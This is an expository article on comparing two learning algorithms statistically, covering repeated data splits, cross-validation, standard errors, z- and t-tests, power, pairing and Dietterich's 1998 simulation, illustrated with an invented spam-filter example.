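# Comparing two learning algorithms over repeated data splits: standard errors, z-tests and the smallest detectable difference

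## What is measured when two learning algorithms are compared

A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns a training set, a set of examples with known answers, into a predictor, a function that gives an answer for any new example. Researchers who propose a new learning algorithm usually benchmark it against an older one. They train both on the same data, count the mistakes each makes on examples held out of training, and compare the counts. These counts are noisy because they depend on which examples are held out, and holding out different ones sometimes changes the counts by more than the gap between the two algorithms.

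The noise matters most when data are scarce, as they often are. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) found that more than half of the most used fifth of datasets on OpenML, a public repository, have fewer than 1,000 examples. The example here is a dataset of 1,000 emails, each labelled by a person as junk or not junk. Algorithm A trains a small neural network. Algorithm B grows a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the email. A random 80/20 split puts 800 emails in the training part and 200 in the test part. On those 200, A's network makes 31 mistakes and B's tree makes 36.

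### Predictors, algorithms and risk

Those two counts describe one network and one tree, not the learning algorithms A and B. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, explains the difference with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains one classifier and builds it into the device, so it needs to know that classifier's accuracy. A company that sells a mail program with a learning junk filter has to choose a learning algorithm. The program retrains on the messages each customer flags, so every customer ends up with a different filter, and the company never sees most of them. *Look before you leap* (2015), a workshop paper on cross-validation, makes the same distinction and adds that each question needs its own statistics. It also suggests that with little data it is sometimes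 better to run no test at all.

In research papers, "A beats B" usually means that algorithm A produces better predictors than algorithm B on average, from training sets of a given size.

To say that one algorithm is better than another, we need a measure of how well each predicts. The loss is the penalty for a single prediction. In classification it is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and for numerical predictions it is often the squared error. The empirical risk of a predictor is its average loss on a test set. With the 0-or-1 loss, this is the error rate, so 31 mistakes in 200 emails give an empirical risk of 15.5%. The expected risk is the average loss over the whole population from which the examples came, here all the mail that the source of these 1,000 emails might have supplied. Researchers have to estimate the expected risk because they can't compute it.

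One way to get a steadier estimate is to split the dataset again, train both algorithms afresh, and repeat. The mean empirical risk is the average of the empirical risks over k such splits. With ten splits the invented record might look like this:

| Split | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's mistakes in 200 | 31 | 25 | 38 | 32 | 26 | 37 | 28 | 23 | 33 | 27 | 30 |
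| B's mistakes in 200 | 36 | 31 | 41 | 35 | 32 | 42 | 30 | 29 | 37 | 27 | 34 |

A's mean empirical risk is 15% and B's is 17%. Both algorithms ran on the same ten splits, which is called pairing. Pairing helps because a test part with many hard-to-classify emails is hard for both algorithms. A's error count ranges from 23 to 38 across the splits, while the gap between A and B stays between 0 and 6.

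### Three ways to draw the splits

The simplest scheme draws each split at random, independently of the others. It is usually called random splits, repeated holdout or Monte Carlo cross-validation. The researcher can choose the size of the test part and the number of splits separately, and can add more splits at any time. But the test parts overlap. Two test parts of 200 emails share 40 on average, and the number of times each email is used for testing varies by chance. Some researchers stratify the draw to give each part the same proportion of junk as the whole dataset.

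K-fold cross-validation removes that element of chance. It divides the data into K equal parts and uses each part once as the test set, training on the other K − 1 parts. Five parts reproduce the 80/20 proportion, and any two of the five training sets share 600 emails, although the test sets don't overlap. The choice of K determines both the number of splits and the training size, so ten parts give ten splits that each train on 900 emails. To get more splits at the same training size, researchers repeat the pass with a new random division. Leave-one-out is the extreme case, with as many parts as examples.

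Out-of-bootstrap sampling draws the training set with replacement, so some emails appear in it several times, and those never drawn form the test set. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, shows that the probability of an email being left out of all n draws is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. This is about 0.368 for any dataset of reasonable size, so a training set of 1,000 draws contains about 632 different emails. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, chose this scheme because it let them vary the number of splits without changing the size of the training set, and because they considered it a better imitation of drawing fresh datasets. Its drawback is that an algorithm learns less from duplicates than it would from new examples.

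For ten splits of the 1,000 emails the three schemes compare as follows.

| | Ten random splits | 5-fold, two passes | Ten out-of-bootstrap splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different emails in training | 800 | 800 | about 632 |
| Emails available for testing | 200 | 200 | about 368 |
| Times an email is in the test part | 2 on average | exactly 2 | 3.7 on average |
| Emails never in a test part | about 107 | none | about 10 |

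O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, call a scheme "balanced" when all examples have equal weight in testing and equal weight in training. K-fold cross-validation is balanced by construction, unlike random splits and the bootstrap.

### Why the scores vary

The most obvious source of variation is the choice of test examples. A predictor that misclassifies 15% of all mail will not misclassify exactly 30 emails in every test set of 200. If its mistakes are independent, its error rate on such a test set typically differs from 15% by √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points. Four times as many test emails would halve that difference. Wrong labels also affect the measured error rate. As Dietterich points out, if a fixed share of the test examples is randomly mislabeled, no algorithm can get its error rate below that share.

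The training examples matter too, and more for some algorithms than for others. Decision trees are known to be especially sensitive to them, because a handful of different emails in the training part can change the first question in the tree and everything below it.

Training is also random for many algorithms. A neural network starts from random weights and passes through the training emails in a random order, so two runs on the same 800 emails produce different networks. Bouthillier and colleagues also list random alterations of the training data and dropout (switching off random units of the network during training). They measured how much each source of randomness contributes on five deep-learning tasks.

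Hyperparameters are settings that training itself does not determine, such as the maximum depth of the tree or the step size with which the network updates its weights. Researchers usually try several values and keep the one that does best on a validation part set aside from the training data. The result depends on which emails land in the validation part and, in a random search, on which values are drawn. Even a fixed grid has end points that somebody chose more or less arbitrarily. Eve and colleagues count the whole search as part of the learning algorithm, provided that it uses only training data. On that view, "algorithm B" means growing trees and choosing their depth, and a complete repetition of the experiment repeats the search as well.

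### The dataset target and the population target

The mean of A's empirical risk over ten splits is an estimate of the dataset target, which is the average of that risk over every possible 80/20 split of the 1,000 emails and over all of A's internal randomness. This average exists, but there are more than 10²¹⁵ such splits, too many to run. Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, picture a hat that contains the scores of all possible splits of the dataset. Running k random splits is like drawing k scores from the hat with replacement, and the dataset target is the mean of all the scores in it.

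An algorithm's population target is its expected risk on fresh test emails after training on 800 fresh emails from the same source. A comparison of A and B estimates the difference between their targets.

If the source supplied many datasets of 1,000 emails, the mean of their dataset targets would be the population target, but the two targets differ for any single dataset. For example, if the decision tree, B, often misclassifies newsletters and this sample contains unusually few of them, B's error rate will be too low in split after split, because every split draws on the same 1,000 emails. O'Connell and Speiser therefore divide the variance of a cross-validation estimate into sampling variance, which comes from having this dataset and not another, and split noise, which comes from the random choice of splits.

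To claim that A is the better algorithm for this kind of mail, a researcher needs the population target. The dataset target concerns a narrower question of reproducibility, which is whether a second laboratory using the same 1,000 emails and other random splits would also put A ahead. Vanwinckelen and Blockeel (2012), in *On Estimating Model Accuracy with Repeated Cross-Validation*, consider the dataset target of little interest. That seems right for anyone who wants to know how a predictor will do in practice. It is less convincing for a public benchmark, where many groups use the same dataset and a ranking that depends on the random seed is itself a nuisance.

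The blood-cell company cares about the expected risk of one particular trained predictor, which differs from both targets. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved for ordinary least-squares regression that cross-validation estimates the average error over many training sets more accurately than it estimates the error of the model at hand. Vanwinckelen and Blockeel show how much the two can differ. They treated large datasets as populations, sampled 1,000 examples from each, and averaged 30 passes of ten-fold cross-validation. For a decision-tree algorithm on the *nursery* dataset, the average accuracy was 87.5% (95% confidence interval 87.1% to 87.9%), but the tree trained on all 1,000 examples scored 91.2% on the rest of the population. On the *mushroom* dataset, the two figures were 99.0% and 99.1%.

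Part of such a gap comes from the size of the training set. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that cross-validation tends to overestimate an algorithm's error, because it trains the algorithm on fewer examples than the full dataset holds and accuracy generally improves with more data. This matters little for a comparison if both algorithms lose about the same amount of accuracy. Dietterich explicitly assumes this, requiring that the difference between A and B change only slowly between 800 and 1,000 training examples.

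### Statistical terms

The variance of a set of scores is the average squared distance from their mean. For A's ten error rates it is 0.00064 (dividing by nine, as is usual for a sample of ten). The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and has the same unit as the scores. It is about 2.5 percentage points for both A and B.

The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate, such as a mean. For k independent scores, it is the standard deviation of one score divided by √k, so A's mean of 15% has a standard error of 2.5/√10, or 0.8 points. This describes how much the mean would vary if ten new splits of the same 1,000 emails were drawn, and thus how far it is likely to be from the dataset target. The differences between A and B on each split have a standard deviation of only 1.0 point, so their mean of 2 points has a standard error of 0.3. If A and B had been run on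 separately drawn splits, the variances of their means would have added, giving the difference a standard error of 1.1 points. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend pairing, which means running both algorithms on the same splits.

A null hypothesis is the assumption of no difference that a test is used to refute. In Dietterich's version, the two algorithms have the same error rate on a randomly drawn test example after training on a randomly drawn training set of fixed size. In the example, this would mean that A and B both misclassify, say, 16% of new emails on average after training on 800 emails. The false positive rate is how often a test detects a difference when the null hypothesis is true. If 100 research groups each collected their own 1,000 emails and compared two equally good algorithms using a test with a 5% false positive rate, about five of them would conclude that one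 algorithm was better. Power is how often a test detects a difference that exists. If A is 2 percentage points better and the test has 80% power for a difference of that size, about 80 of the 100 groups will detect it.

The normal distribution is a bell curve in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. If A's scores follow it, with a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 2.5 points, 95% of them fall between about 10% and 20%, as all ten in the table do. The t distribution is a similar curve with heavier tails. It replaces the normal distribution when the standard deviation is estimated from a few scores, because that estimate may be too small by chance. The multiplier of 1.96 then becomes 2.26 with ten scores and 1.984 with 100.

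## The z-test on mean risk over k independent runs

A run is one complete repetition of the experiment, from drawing the split to testing the trained predictor. Suppose algorithm A's error rate has standard deviation σ across runs, and a researcher averages the error rates from k runs. If the runs are independent, the variances add, so the sum of the k error rates has variance kσ². Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves σ²/k. The standard error of the mean is the square root of this, σ/√k. It is about a third of σ with ten runs and a tenth of σ with a hundred. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

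### The critical difference

A comparison involves two means, and both are noisy. If A and B run on separately drawn splits, the variance of the difference between their means is σ_A²/k + σ_B²/k. A z-test divides the observed difference by the square root of this sum and compares the result with a fixed point on the normal curve. Bouthillier and colleagues write the test as a threshold. To count as a real difference, the gap between the two mean risks must be at least

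z₀.₀₅ × √((σ_A² + σ_B²) / k).

Here z₀.₀₅ is 1.645, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. It is for a one-sided test, which checks only whether A is better than B. A researcher who would report a difference in either direction needs a two-sided test, with 2.5% in each tail and a multiplier of 1.96. The paper describes the threshold as controlling false detections "at a rate of 95%", but the correct rate is 5%. The 95% is how often two equally good algorithms produce no false detection.

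The choice between the two multipliers can determine whether a difference is significant. In the invented record of ten email splits, each algorithm's scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, and A is ahead by 2 points. If we ignore the pairing, the critical difference is 1.8 points for a one-sided test and 2.2 points for a two-sided one, so A's lead is significant only in the one-sided test. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for beginning researchers, Krishnamachari (2026) advises a two-sided test unless the researcher had a strong reason to expect one direction and committed to it before seeing the data.

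The multipliers also assume that the difference between the means is normally distributed. When k is large, this is approximately true even if individual scores are not normal, because averages of many independent scores tend towards a normal distribution. When k is small, the shape of the score distribution matters more.

### The minimum detectable difference

The smallest improvement that an experiment can reliably detect is larger than the critical difference. If A's true advantage exactly equals the critical difference, the test has a power of only 50%, because the observed difference is distributed symmetrically around the true one and so falls below the threshold in half of all experiments.

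For more power, the true difference has to lie above the threshold by some margin. If β is the acceptable probability of missing it, the margin is z_β standard errors, and the minimum detectable difference is

(z_α + z_β) × √((σ_A² + σ_B²) / k),

where α is the false positive rate. For 80% power, β is 20% and z_β is 0.84. In a one-sided test at 5% the two multipliers add up to 2.49, so the minimum detectable difference is about one and a half times the critical difference. With a standard deviation of 1 point for both algorithms, the values in percentage points are:

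| Runs per algorithm (k) | Critical difference | Minimum detectable difference at 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 3.52 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.35 |

The row for one run presupposes that the standard deviation is known from elsewhere, since a single score reveals nothing about its own variability.

A researcher planning an experiment usually starts from the difference worth finding, Δ, and solves for the number of runs:

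k = (z_α + z_β)² × (σ_A² + σ_B²) / Δ².

With standard deviations of 1 point, detecting a difference of half a point with a one-sided test takes about 50 runs of each algorithm, and detecting a quarter of a point takes about 198. A two-sided test raises these numbers to 63 and 252. The number of runs also grows with the square of the standard deviation, so with the 2.5-point standard deviation of the email example, detecting half a point with a one-sided test would take about 310 runs of each algorithm.

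### What pairing saves

These numbers apply when A and B run on separate splits. If they share splits, their scores are usually correlated, and the variance of the difference on one split becomes

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B,

where r is the correlation between A's and B's scores on the same split. The last term is the shared part of the noise, which cancels in the subtraction. When both standard deviations equal σ, the expression simplifies to 2σ²(1 − r), so pairing multiplies the required number of runs by 1 − r. At r = 0.8 a fifth of the runs suffice, and the 50 runs for half a point become 10. In the email record r is 0.92, which is why the standard error was so much smaller with pairing.

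In an appendix that recommends pairing, Bouthillier and colleagues give the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as σ_A + σ_B. This contradicts their own threshold, which correctly adds the variances. The unpaired standard deviation is √(σ_A² + σ_B²), or 1.41 points rather than 2 when both algorithms have a standard deviation of 1 point. σ_A + σ_B would be right only if the two algorithms' results were perfectly negatively correlated across splits (r = −1). When the standard deviations are equal, planning an unpaired experiment with σ_A + σ_B leads to twice as many training runs as necessary and exaggerates how many runs pairing saves.

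The size of r depends on what the two runs share. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured it in an economic simulator where a government learns a tax policy, with and without a universal basic income. Both versions ran from the same 22 random seeds. (A random seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed reproduces the same random choices.) The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the outcome and on the government's objective. For one objective, the basic income lowered a standard index of wealth inequality by 0.039. The paired analysis gave a 95% confidence interval for the change of −0.052 to −0.027, which excludes zero. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave an interval of −0.097 to +0.018, which includes zero.

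The two policies in that simulator differ in a single instrument, so high correlations are not surprising. Two unrelated learning algorithms may have much less in common. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that sharing a seed for the initial weights does little when A and B are networks of different architectures. They still recommend pairing when in doubt because it does no harm. That is nearly true, but Sharma notes that a negative correlation makes pairing worse than independent runs. With very few runs, even a small positive correlation may not be enough to make pairing worthwhile, because of how the t-test works.

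### When the standard deviation is an estimate

The z-test treats σ_A and σ_B as known, but researchers nearly always estimate them from the same k scores, and a handful of scores gives a poor estimate. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) reports a simulation with normally distributed scores and a true standard deviation of 1. With five scores, the estimates of that standard deviation averaged 0.94 and had a standard deviation of 0.34.

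Underestimating σ makes the threshold too low. With five paired runs, using the multiplier 1.96 as if σ were known gives a false positive rate of 12% instead of 5%. The rate is 8% with ten pairs and 6% with thirty. The t-test corrects this with a larger multiplier. For five unpaired runs of each algorithm, the one-sided multiplier is 1.86 instead of 1.645, which raises the critical difference in the table from 1.04 to 1.18 points. For ten runs it rises from 0.74 to 0.78, and for a hundred the change is too small to show after rounding.

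The ordinary t-test for two samples assumes that both algorithms are equally variable. Welch's t-test drops that assumption. It divides the difference between the means by √((s_A² + s_B²)/k), where s_A and s_B are the estimated standard deviations, and takes its multiplier from a t distribution with

ν = (k − 1) × (s_A² + s_B²)² / (s_A⁴ + s_B⁴)

degrees of freedom. Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails and a larger multiplier. If the two estimates are equal, ν is 2(k − 1). If one algorithm is far noisier than the other, ν falls towards k − 1, because nearly all the information about the noise then comes from one set of runs.

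Colas and colleagues compared two variants of DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns by trial and error in an environment, and its score is the reward it collects. Five runs of each variant gave mean scores of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The standard error of the difference is 745 points. The threshold for a one-sided z-test is 1,226 points, so the observed gap of 1,382 would be significant. Welch's test, with 7.4 degrees of freedom, has a threshold of about 1,400, so the gap falls just short of significance.

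They then asked how often Welch's test would miss a true difference of 1,382 points. With five runs of each algorithm, it would miss the difference 51% of the time, as expected for a difference so close to the threshold. With ten runs, it would miss it 19% of the time. They ran each algorithm ten times and observed a gap of 1,633 points, and this time the test rejected the null hypothesis.

Errors in the standard deviations estimated from pilot runs carry over into a calculation of this kind. For a true difference of 0.9 standard deviations, Colas and colleagues found that 17 runs give 80% power. A researcher who estimated the standard deviation as 0.60 instead of 1 from five pilot runs would plan for only 7. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the formula gives. Few researchers are likely to follow this advice when training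 takes a lot of compute, since many published comparisons contain fewer than 20 runs in total.

A paired t-test on five differences has 4 degrees of freedom, against 8 for two separate groups of five, which raises the two-sided multiplier from 2.31 to 2.78. Pairing therefore lowers the typical threshold only if r is above about 0.3. With ten pairs, r only has to be above about 0.14.

### False positives and power in reinforcement learning

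Reinforcement learning is convenient for checking how these tests behave because the runs don't have to share a fixed dataset. With each new random seed, the algorithm starts afresh and collects new experience from the environment, so runs with different seeds are independent repetitions.

Colas and colleagues opened their 2018 paper by comparing two groups of five runs of the same algorithm on Half-Cheetah. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031, meaning that equally good algorithms would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. To see how often such false positives occur, they repeatedly drew two groups at random from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a significant difference. At a nominal rate of 5%, Welch's test gave false positives slightly more than 5% of the time for small groups. The bootstrap test, which resamples the observed scores many times and checks whether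 the middle 95% of the resampled differences include zero, gave them about 10% of the time for groups of fewer than ten runs.

A larger study followed. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared six tests:

- the ordinary t-test and Welch's t-test
- the Mann-Whitney test and a t-test on ranks, which replace the scores by their rank order
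- the bootstrap test
- a permutation test, which shuffles the labels A and B among the scores

They drew artificial scores from normal, skewed and bimodal (two-humped) distributions. They also used real scores from 192 runs each of the algorithms SAC and TD3 on Half-Cheetah.

When both algorithms' scores came from the same normal distribution, the false positive rates of the two t-tests stayed close to the nominal 5%. The bootstrap test had a far higher rate unless there were more than about 40 runs per algorithm, and the permutation test and the ranked t-test were unreliable with fewer than five. All the tests had problems with unusual distributions. When one distribution was skewed, the t-tests' false positive rate rose to about 10%, and adding runs did not lower it. The rank tests did worse when comparing a skewed distribution with a symmetric one, and their false positive rate increased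 with more runs.

That last result is partly due to how the simulation counted errors. It gave the two distributions equal medians and treated every rejection as an error. But as Krishnamachari explains, the Mann-Whitney test checks whether values from one distribution tend to exceed values from the other, which can be true even when the medians are equal. The test can still mislead a researcher who wants to compare means or medians, since it may report a difference that isn't there. Rank tests have an advantage when both algorithms' scores are skewed in the same way. With 20 runs each and a true difference of half a standard deviation, the Mann-Whitney test had 63% power and Welch's test had 40%.

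The power simulations also allow a check on the z formula. The table shows how often a two-sided Welch's test at the 5% level found a true difference between two normal distributions with equal standard deviations. The numbers in brackets are the power that the z formula gives for the same case.

| Runs per algorithm | Difference of 0.5 standard deviations | 1 standard deviation | 2 standard deviations |
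|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% (9%) | 12% (23%) | 37% (69%) |
| 5 | 9% (12%) | 27% (35%) | 77% (89%) |
| 10 | 19% (20%) | 55% (61%) | 99% (99%) |
| 20 | 34% (35%) | 86% (89%) | |
| 30 | 48% (49%) | 97% (97%) | |

The formula is accurate enough for planning with ten or more runs, but with three it can overstate the power by a factor of two. For a difference of half a standard deviation, Welch's test reached 69% power at 50 runs and 94% at 100.

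The bootstrap test's apparent advantage with few runs is misleading, because most of its detections with two runs per algorithm must be false alarms that happen to coincide with a true difference. Its power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation was 30% with two runs but fell to 21% with five, and more data should not make a real difference harder to find.

For the real scores, the average difference between SAC and TD3 was 0.93 standard deviations. Colas and colleagues write that tests on means need 10 to 15 runs per algorithm for 80% power and tests on medians need 15 to 20, but the column headings in their table of results for this pair appear to be out of order. The columns headed as t-tests show zero power with two runs per algorithm, as a rank test would, because no ranking of two scores against two is unusual enough to reject at 5%. With the headings corrected, the rank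 tests need 10 to 15 runs and the t-tests need 15 to 20, compared with 19 from the z formula.

They recommend Welch's test, with a false positive rate of 1% instead of 5% when the distributions are in doubt. The stricter level requires about 50% more runs for the same power.

### Recommended and actual numbers of runs

Guides from 2026 mostly agree on the formulas but not on which test to use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls a result from one seed "an anecdote" and gives the t-based interval, but often prefers the bootstrap because scores in reinforcement learning tend to be skewed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) considers Welch's test the more defensible default for small independent samples. It treats the bootstrap's 10% false positive rate, found in one study, as a warning rather than a general rule. Krishnamachari sets a minimum of ten seeds, considers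 thirty comfortable, and recommends the bootstrap as the default for confidence intervals unless there are fewer than about eight runs.

The bootstrap advice seems to conflict with the simulations, in which ten runs were far too few for the bootstrap. In a single worked example in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for a good estimate of average performance. With ten to thirty runs, Welch's test therefore seems safer for comparing means, unless the scores are badly skewed.

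*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a different proposal, made by Agarwal and colleagues in 2021, which is to drop the best and worst quarter of the runs and average the rest, so that one extreme run cannot decide the comparison. This changes the quantity being compared, since an algorithm that occasionally fails completely is penalized little for those failures. The survey also reports their finding that comparing only the averages of five runs per task on a set of Atari games gives a false positive rate above 50%. A rate near 50% is expected when no threshold is applied, because either of two equally good algorithms will have the higher average about half the time.

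In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds when training language models by reinforcement learning. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, detecting a true gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per configuration, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 99. Verma concludes that most reported 2-point gains come from too few runs to meet this standard. An observed gain of 2 points would be statistically significant with about 49 runs per configuration, but an experiment of that size would miss half of all true 2-point gains.

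Verma also warns that the standard deviation in the formula must be the one between independently trained runs, not the variation between successive checkpoints of one run or the sampling error from a finite set of test questions. Lowering this standard deviation can take less compute than adding runs. In one of Verma's experiments, a version of the model with weights stored in 4 bits had about a third of the standard deviation of the 16-bit version, which cut the required runs from 56 to about 7.

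The number of runs varies widely in practice. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) uses three seeds in its repeat experiments and acknowledges that its significance tests have limited power. This agrees with the simulations, where three runs give 12% power to detect a difference of one standard deviation. The seeds vary only the reinforcement-learning stage. Every run within a setting starts from the same pretrained model, so the measured spread excludes any variation from the choice of starting model. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 seeds, shared by all variants, and reports bootstrap intervals on the paired differences. Fifty is also the smallest sample for which Colas and colleagues accept the bootstrap.

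### What counts as an independent score

The calculation depends on adding the variances of the k scores, which is valid only if the scores are independent. It is easy to overestimate how many independent scores there are. Krishnamachari gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in a single run and computes a standard error with n = 1,000,000. The packets share one network and one seed, so they are a million observations of one experiment. Similarly, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) takes the training seed as its unit and notes that 200 test questions do not amount to 200 independent seeds.

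Random splits of one dataset count as independent draws for the dataset target, so the standard error σ/√k holds. They are not independent for the population target, because they all share the same 1,000 emails. In that case σ/√k leaves out the sampling variance, which adding more splits does not remove.

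## Dietterich's 1998 simulation of five tests

In 1998 the most popular way to compare two learning algorithms was a paired t-test over about 30 random splits of one dataset. This test leaves out the sampling variance, so it should find differences that don't exist too often. Dietterich measured how often this test and four others do so.

Dietterich asked which of two algorithms will produce more accurate classifiers when trained on datasets of a given size, if the researcher has only one small dataset of that size. This is the eighth of nine statistical questions he lists. The seventh is the same question for a researcher with enough data to set aside a test set and divide the rest into several non-overlapping training sets. Dietterich chose the eighth question, which is harder, because many research datasets are too small to divide this way. No test answers it exactly, since every test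 trains on less than the full dataset.

### Two tests on a single split

McNemar's test needs only one split. The researcher trains both algorithms on the training part and sorts the test examples by which classifier got them wrong. For the first split of the 1,000 emails, where A made 31 mistakes and B made 36, the result might be:

| | B's tree wrong | B's tree right |
|---|---|---|
| A's network wrong | 24 | 7 |
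| A's network right | 12 | 157 |

The 181 emails that both classifiers got right or both got wrong don't help to separate them. On the other 19, only one classifier was wrong. If A and B have the same error rate, each of these 19 mistakes is equally likely to be A's or B's, like the toss of a fair coin. Writing n₀₁ for the mistakes that only A made and n₁₀ for those that only B made, the test statistic is

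(|n₀₁ − n₁₀| − 1)² / (n₀₁ + n₁₀).

The −1 is a continuity correction, needed because counts are whole numbers and the reference distribution (chi-squared with one degree of freedom) is continuous. Two equally good classifiers produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. Here the value is 4²/19, or 0.84, so the difference is not significant. With 19 disagreements, the difference would be significant only if one classifier made at least 15 of the mistakes, a gap of 11 emails or 5.5 percentage points. A gap of five emails can never be significant. Even with the fewest possible disagreements, five emails that B got wrong and A got right, the statistic would be only 4²/5, or 3.2.

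The test for a difference of two proportions uses only the two error rates. It computes

z = (p_A − p_B) / √(2p(1 − p)/n₂),

where p is the average of the two rates, and finds a difference if z is beyond ±1.96. On the email split z is 0.67 in size. The formula treats p_A and p_B as independent, although both come from the same 200 emails, so it usually exaggerates the noise. It gives a standard error of 3.7 points here, while the 19 disagreements imply √19/200, or 2.2 points. With that second standard error and a continuity correction, the test becomes McNemar's. Dietterich examined the uncorrected version because researchers were using it, and he had used it himself.

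Suppose A makes 30 mistakes on 200 test examples and B makes 40. If they share 29 of these mistakes, A alone is wrong on one example and B alone on eleven. That split is as unlikely for equally accurate algorithms as one head in twelve tosses of a fair coin, and McNemar's statistic is 6.75. If they share only five mistakes, the split is 25 to 35 and the statistic is 1.35. The proportions test gives z = 1.32 in both cases.

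Both tests train each algorithm only once, so they need little computation but cannot measure how much the result depends on the training examples or on an algorithm's internal randomness. Dietterich advises using McNemar's test only if the researcher believes these effects are small.

### Two t-tests over many splits

The t-test over repeated random splits, which Dietterich calls the resampled paired t-test, takes the difference between A and B on each of k splits and computes

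t = d̄√k / s,

where d̄ is the mean of the k differences and s their standard deviation. Researchers typically used 30 splits with two thirds of the data for training, for which the threshold is 2.05. On the record of ten email splits, d̄ is 2 points and s is 1 point, so t is 6.3 against a threshold of 2.26. A researcher would report that A is clearly better. But the formula assumes ten independent differences, and the splits overlap.

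The cross-validated t-test applies the same formula to the ten differences from 10-fold cross-validation, where any two training sets still share 80% of the dataset.

Folds can be correlated even when neither the training sets nor the test sets overlap. Dietterich illustrates this with two-fold cross-validation of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new example the label of the closest training example. The dataset consists of a large cluster from one class and a small cluster from another. Both runs go well if the small cluster is divided evenly between the halves, and badly if it all lands in one half. In the second case, one run trains without any example of the small class and misclassifies all of it, while the other may assign test examples from the large class to the small class. On Letter Recognition, a standard dataset of printed letters, Dietterich also found that the differences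 on two folds of a 10-fold cross-validation were significantly correlated. When the two folds came from independent datasets, the differences were not significantly correlated.

### The 5×2cv test

Dietterich developed his own test while investigating why the cross-validated t statistic was sometimes too large. He generated synthetic data with training sets that did not overlap and compared them with the overlapping sets of cross-validation. The overlap made the estimated variance slightly too small, but the numerator was a bigger problem. The mean difference over the folds was occasionally far off because errors that are correlated across folds do not cancel in the average. Replacing the mean with the difference from a single fold corrected the problem.

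The 5×2cv test repeats two-fold cross-validation five times. In each repeat, the researcher divides the data at random into two halves, trains both algorithms on one half and tests them on the other, and then swaps the halves. This gives two differences, d⁽¹⁾ and d⁽²⁾, with mean d̄ and estimated variance

s² = (d⁽¹⁾ − d̄)² + (d⁽²⁾ − d̄)².

The test statistic is the first difference of the first repeat, divided by the square root of the average variance:

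t̃ = d₁⁽¹⁾ / √((s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)/5).

Each repeat contributes one degree of freedom, so the reference is a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and a threshold of 2.57.

Dividing the data in half gives large test sets, which the test needs because its numerator is a single difference. It also gives two training sets with no examples in common, which brings d⁽¹⁾ and d⁽²⁾ closer to independence. They are still not independent, and neither are the five variance estimates, which all come from the same data. Dietterich acknowledges this and relies on experiment instead of proof. His simulated values of t̃ fitted the t distribution well, though the test was slightly too conservative in the tails.

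Dietterich also chose five repeats by experiment. Using fewer or more raised the false positive rate. He suggests that the variance estimate is too noisy with few repeats (a single repeat often gave an estimate of zero), and that the dependence between the variance estimates begins to matter with many. He leaves open whether five is the best number.

The 5×2cv test has only one difference in its numerator, which limits how small a true difference it can detect. Suppose the difference between A and B on one half-split has a standard deviation of 1 point. The critical difference is then 2.6 points, and the true difference has to be about 3.5 points for 80% power. With ten independent paired splits, the z formula gives about 0.9 points instead. Extra repeats of 5×2cv improve only the estimate of the noise, and even if the noise were known exactly, the minimum detectable difference would be 2.8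 points.

### Two artificial algorithms with opposite weaknesses

To measure false positives, Dietterich needed two algorithms with exactly the same error rate, so he first simulated a pair, A and B, that did no learning. Each example had a fixed probability that A would misclassify it and another that B would. A had a lower error rate on the first half of the population than on the second, and B had the reverse. For an overall error rate of 10%, A might misclassify 5% of the first half and 15% of the second. Each trial drew a dataset of 300 examples and applied all five tests to it, with 30 random splits for the repeated-split t-test. Dietterich ran the simulation at four overall error rates and counted how often each test found a difference.

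Dietterich designed this as a near worst case. A sample of 300 seldom contains exactly 150 examples from each half of the population. A typical imbalance is 159 to 141, which, with the error rates above, gives A an expected error of 9.7% on that dataset and B 10.3%. This 0.6-point advantage affects every split. As the splits accumulate, the standard error shrinks towards zero but the advantage remains, so it eventually becomes significant in the t-test. The test then detects a real difference between the algorithms' dataset targets, even though their population targets are equal.

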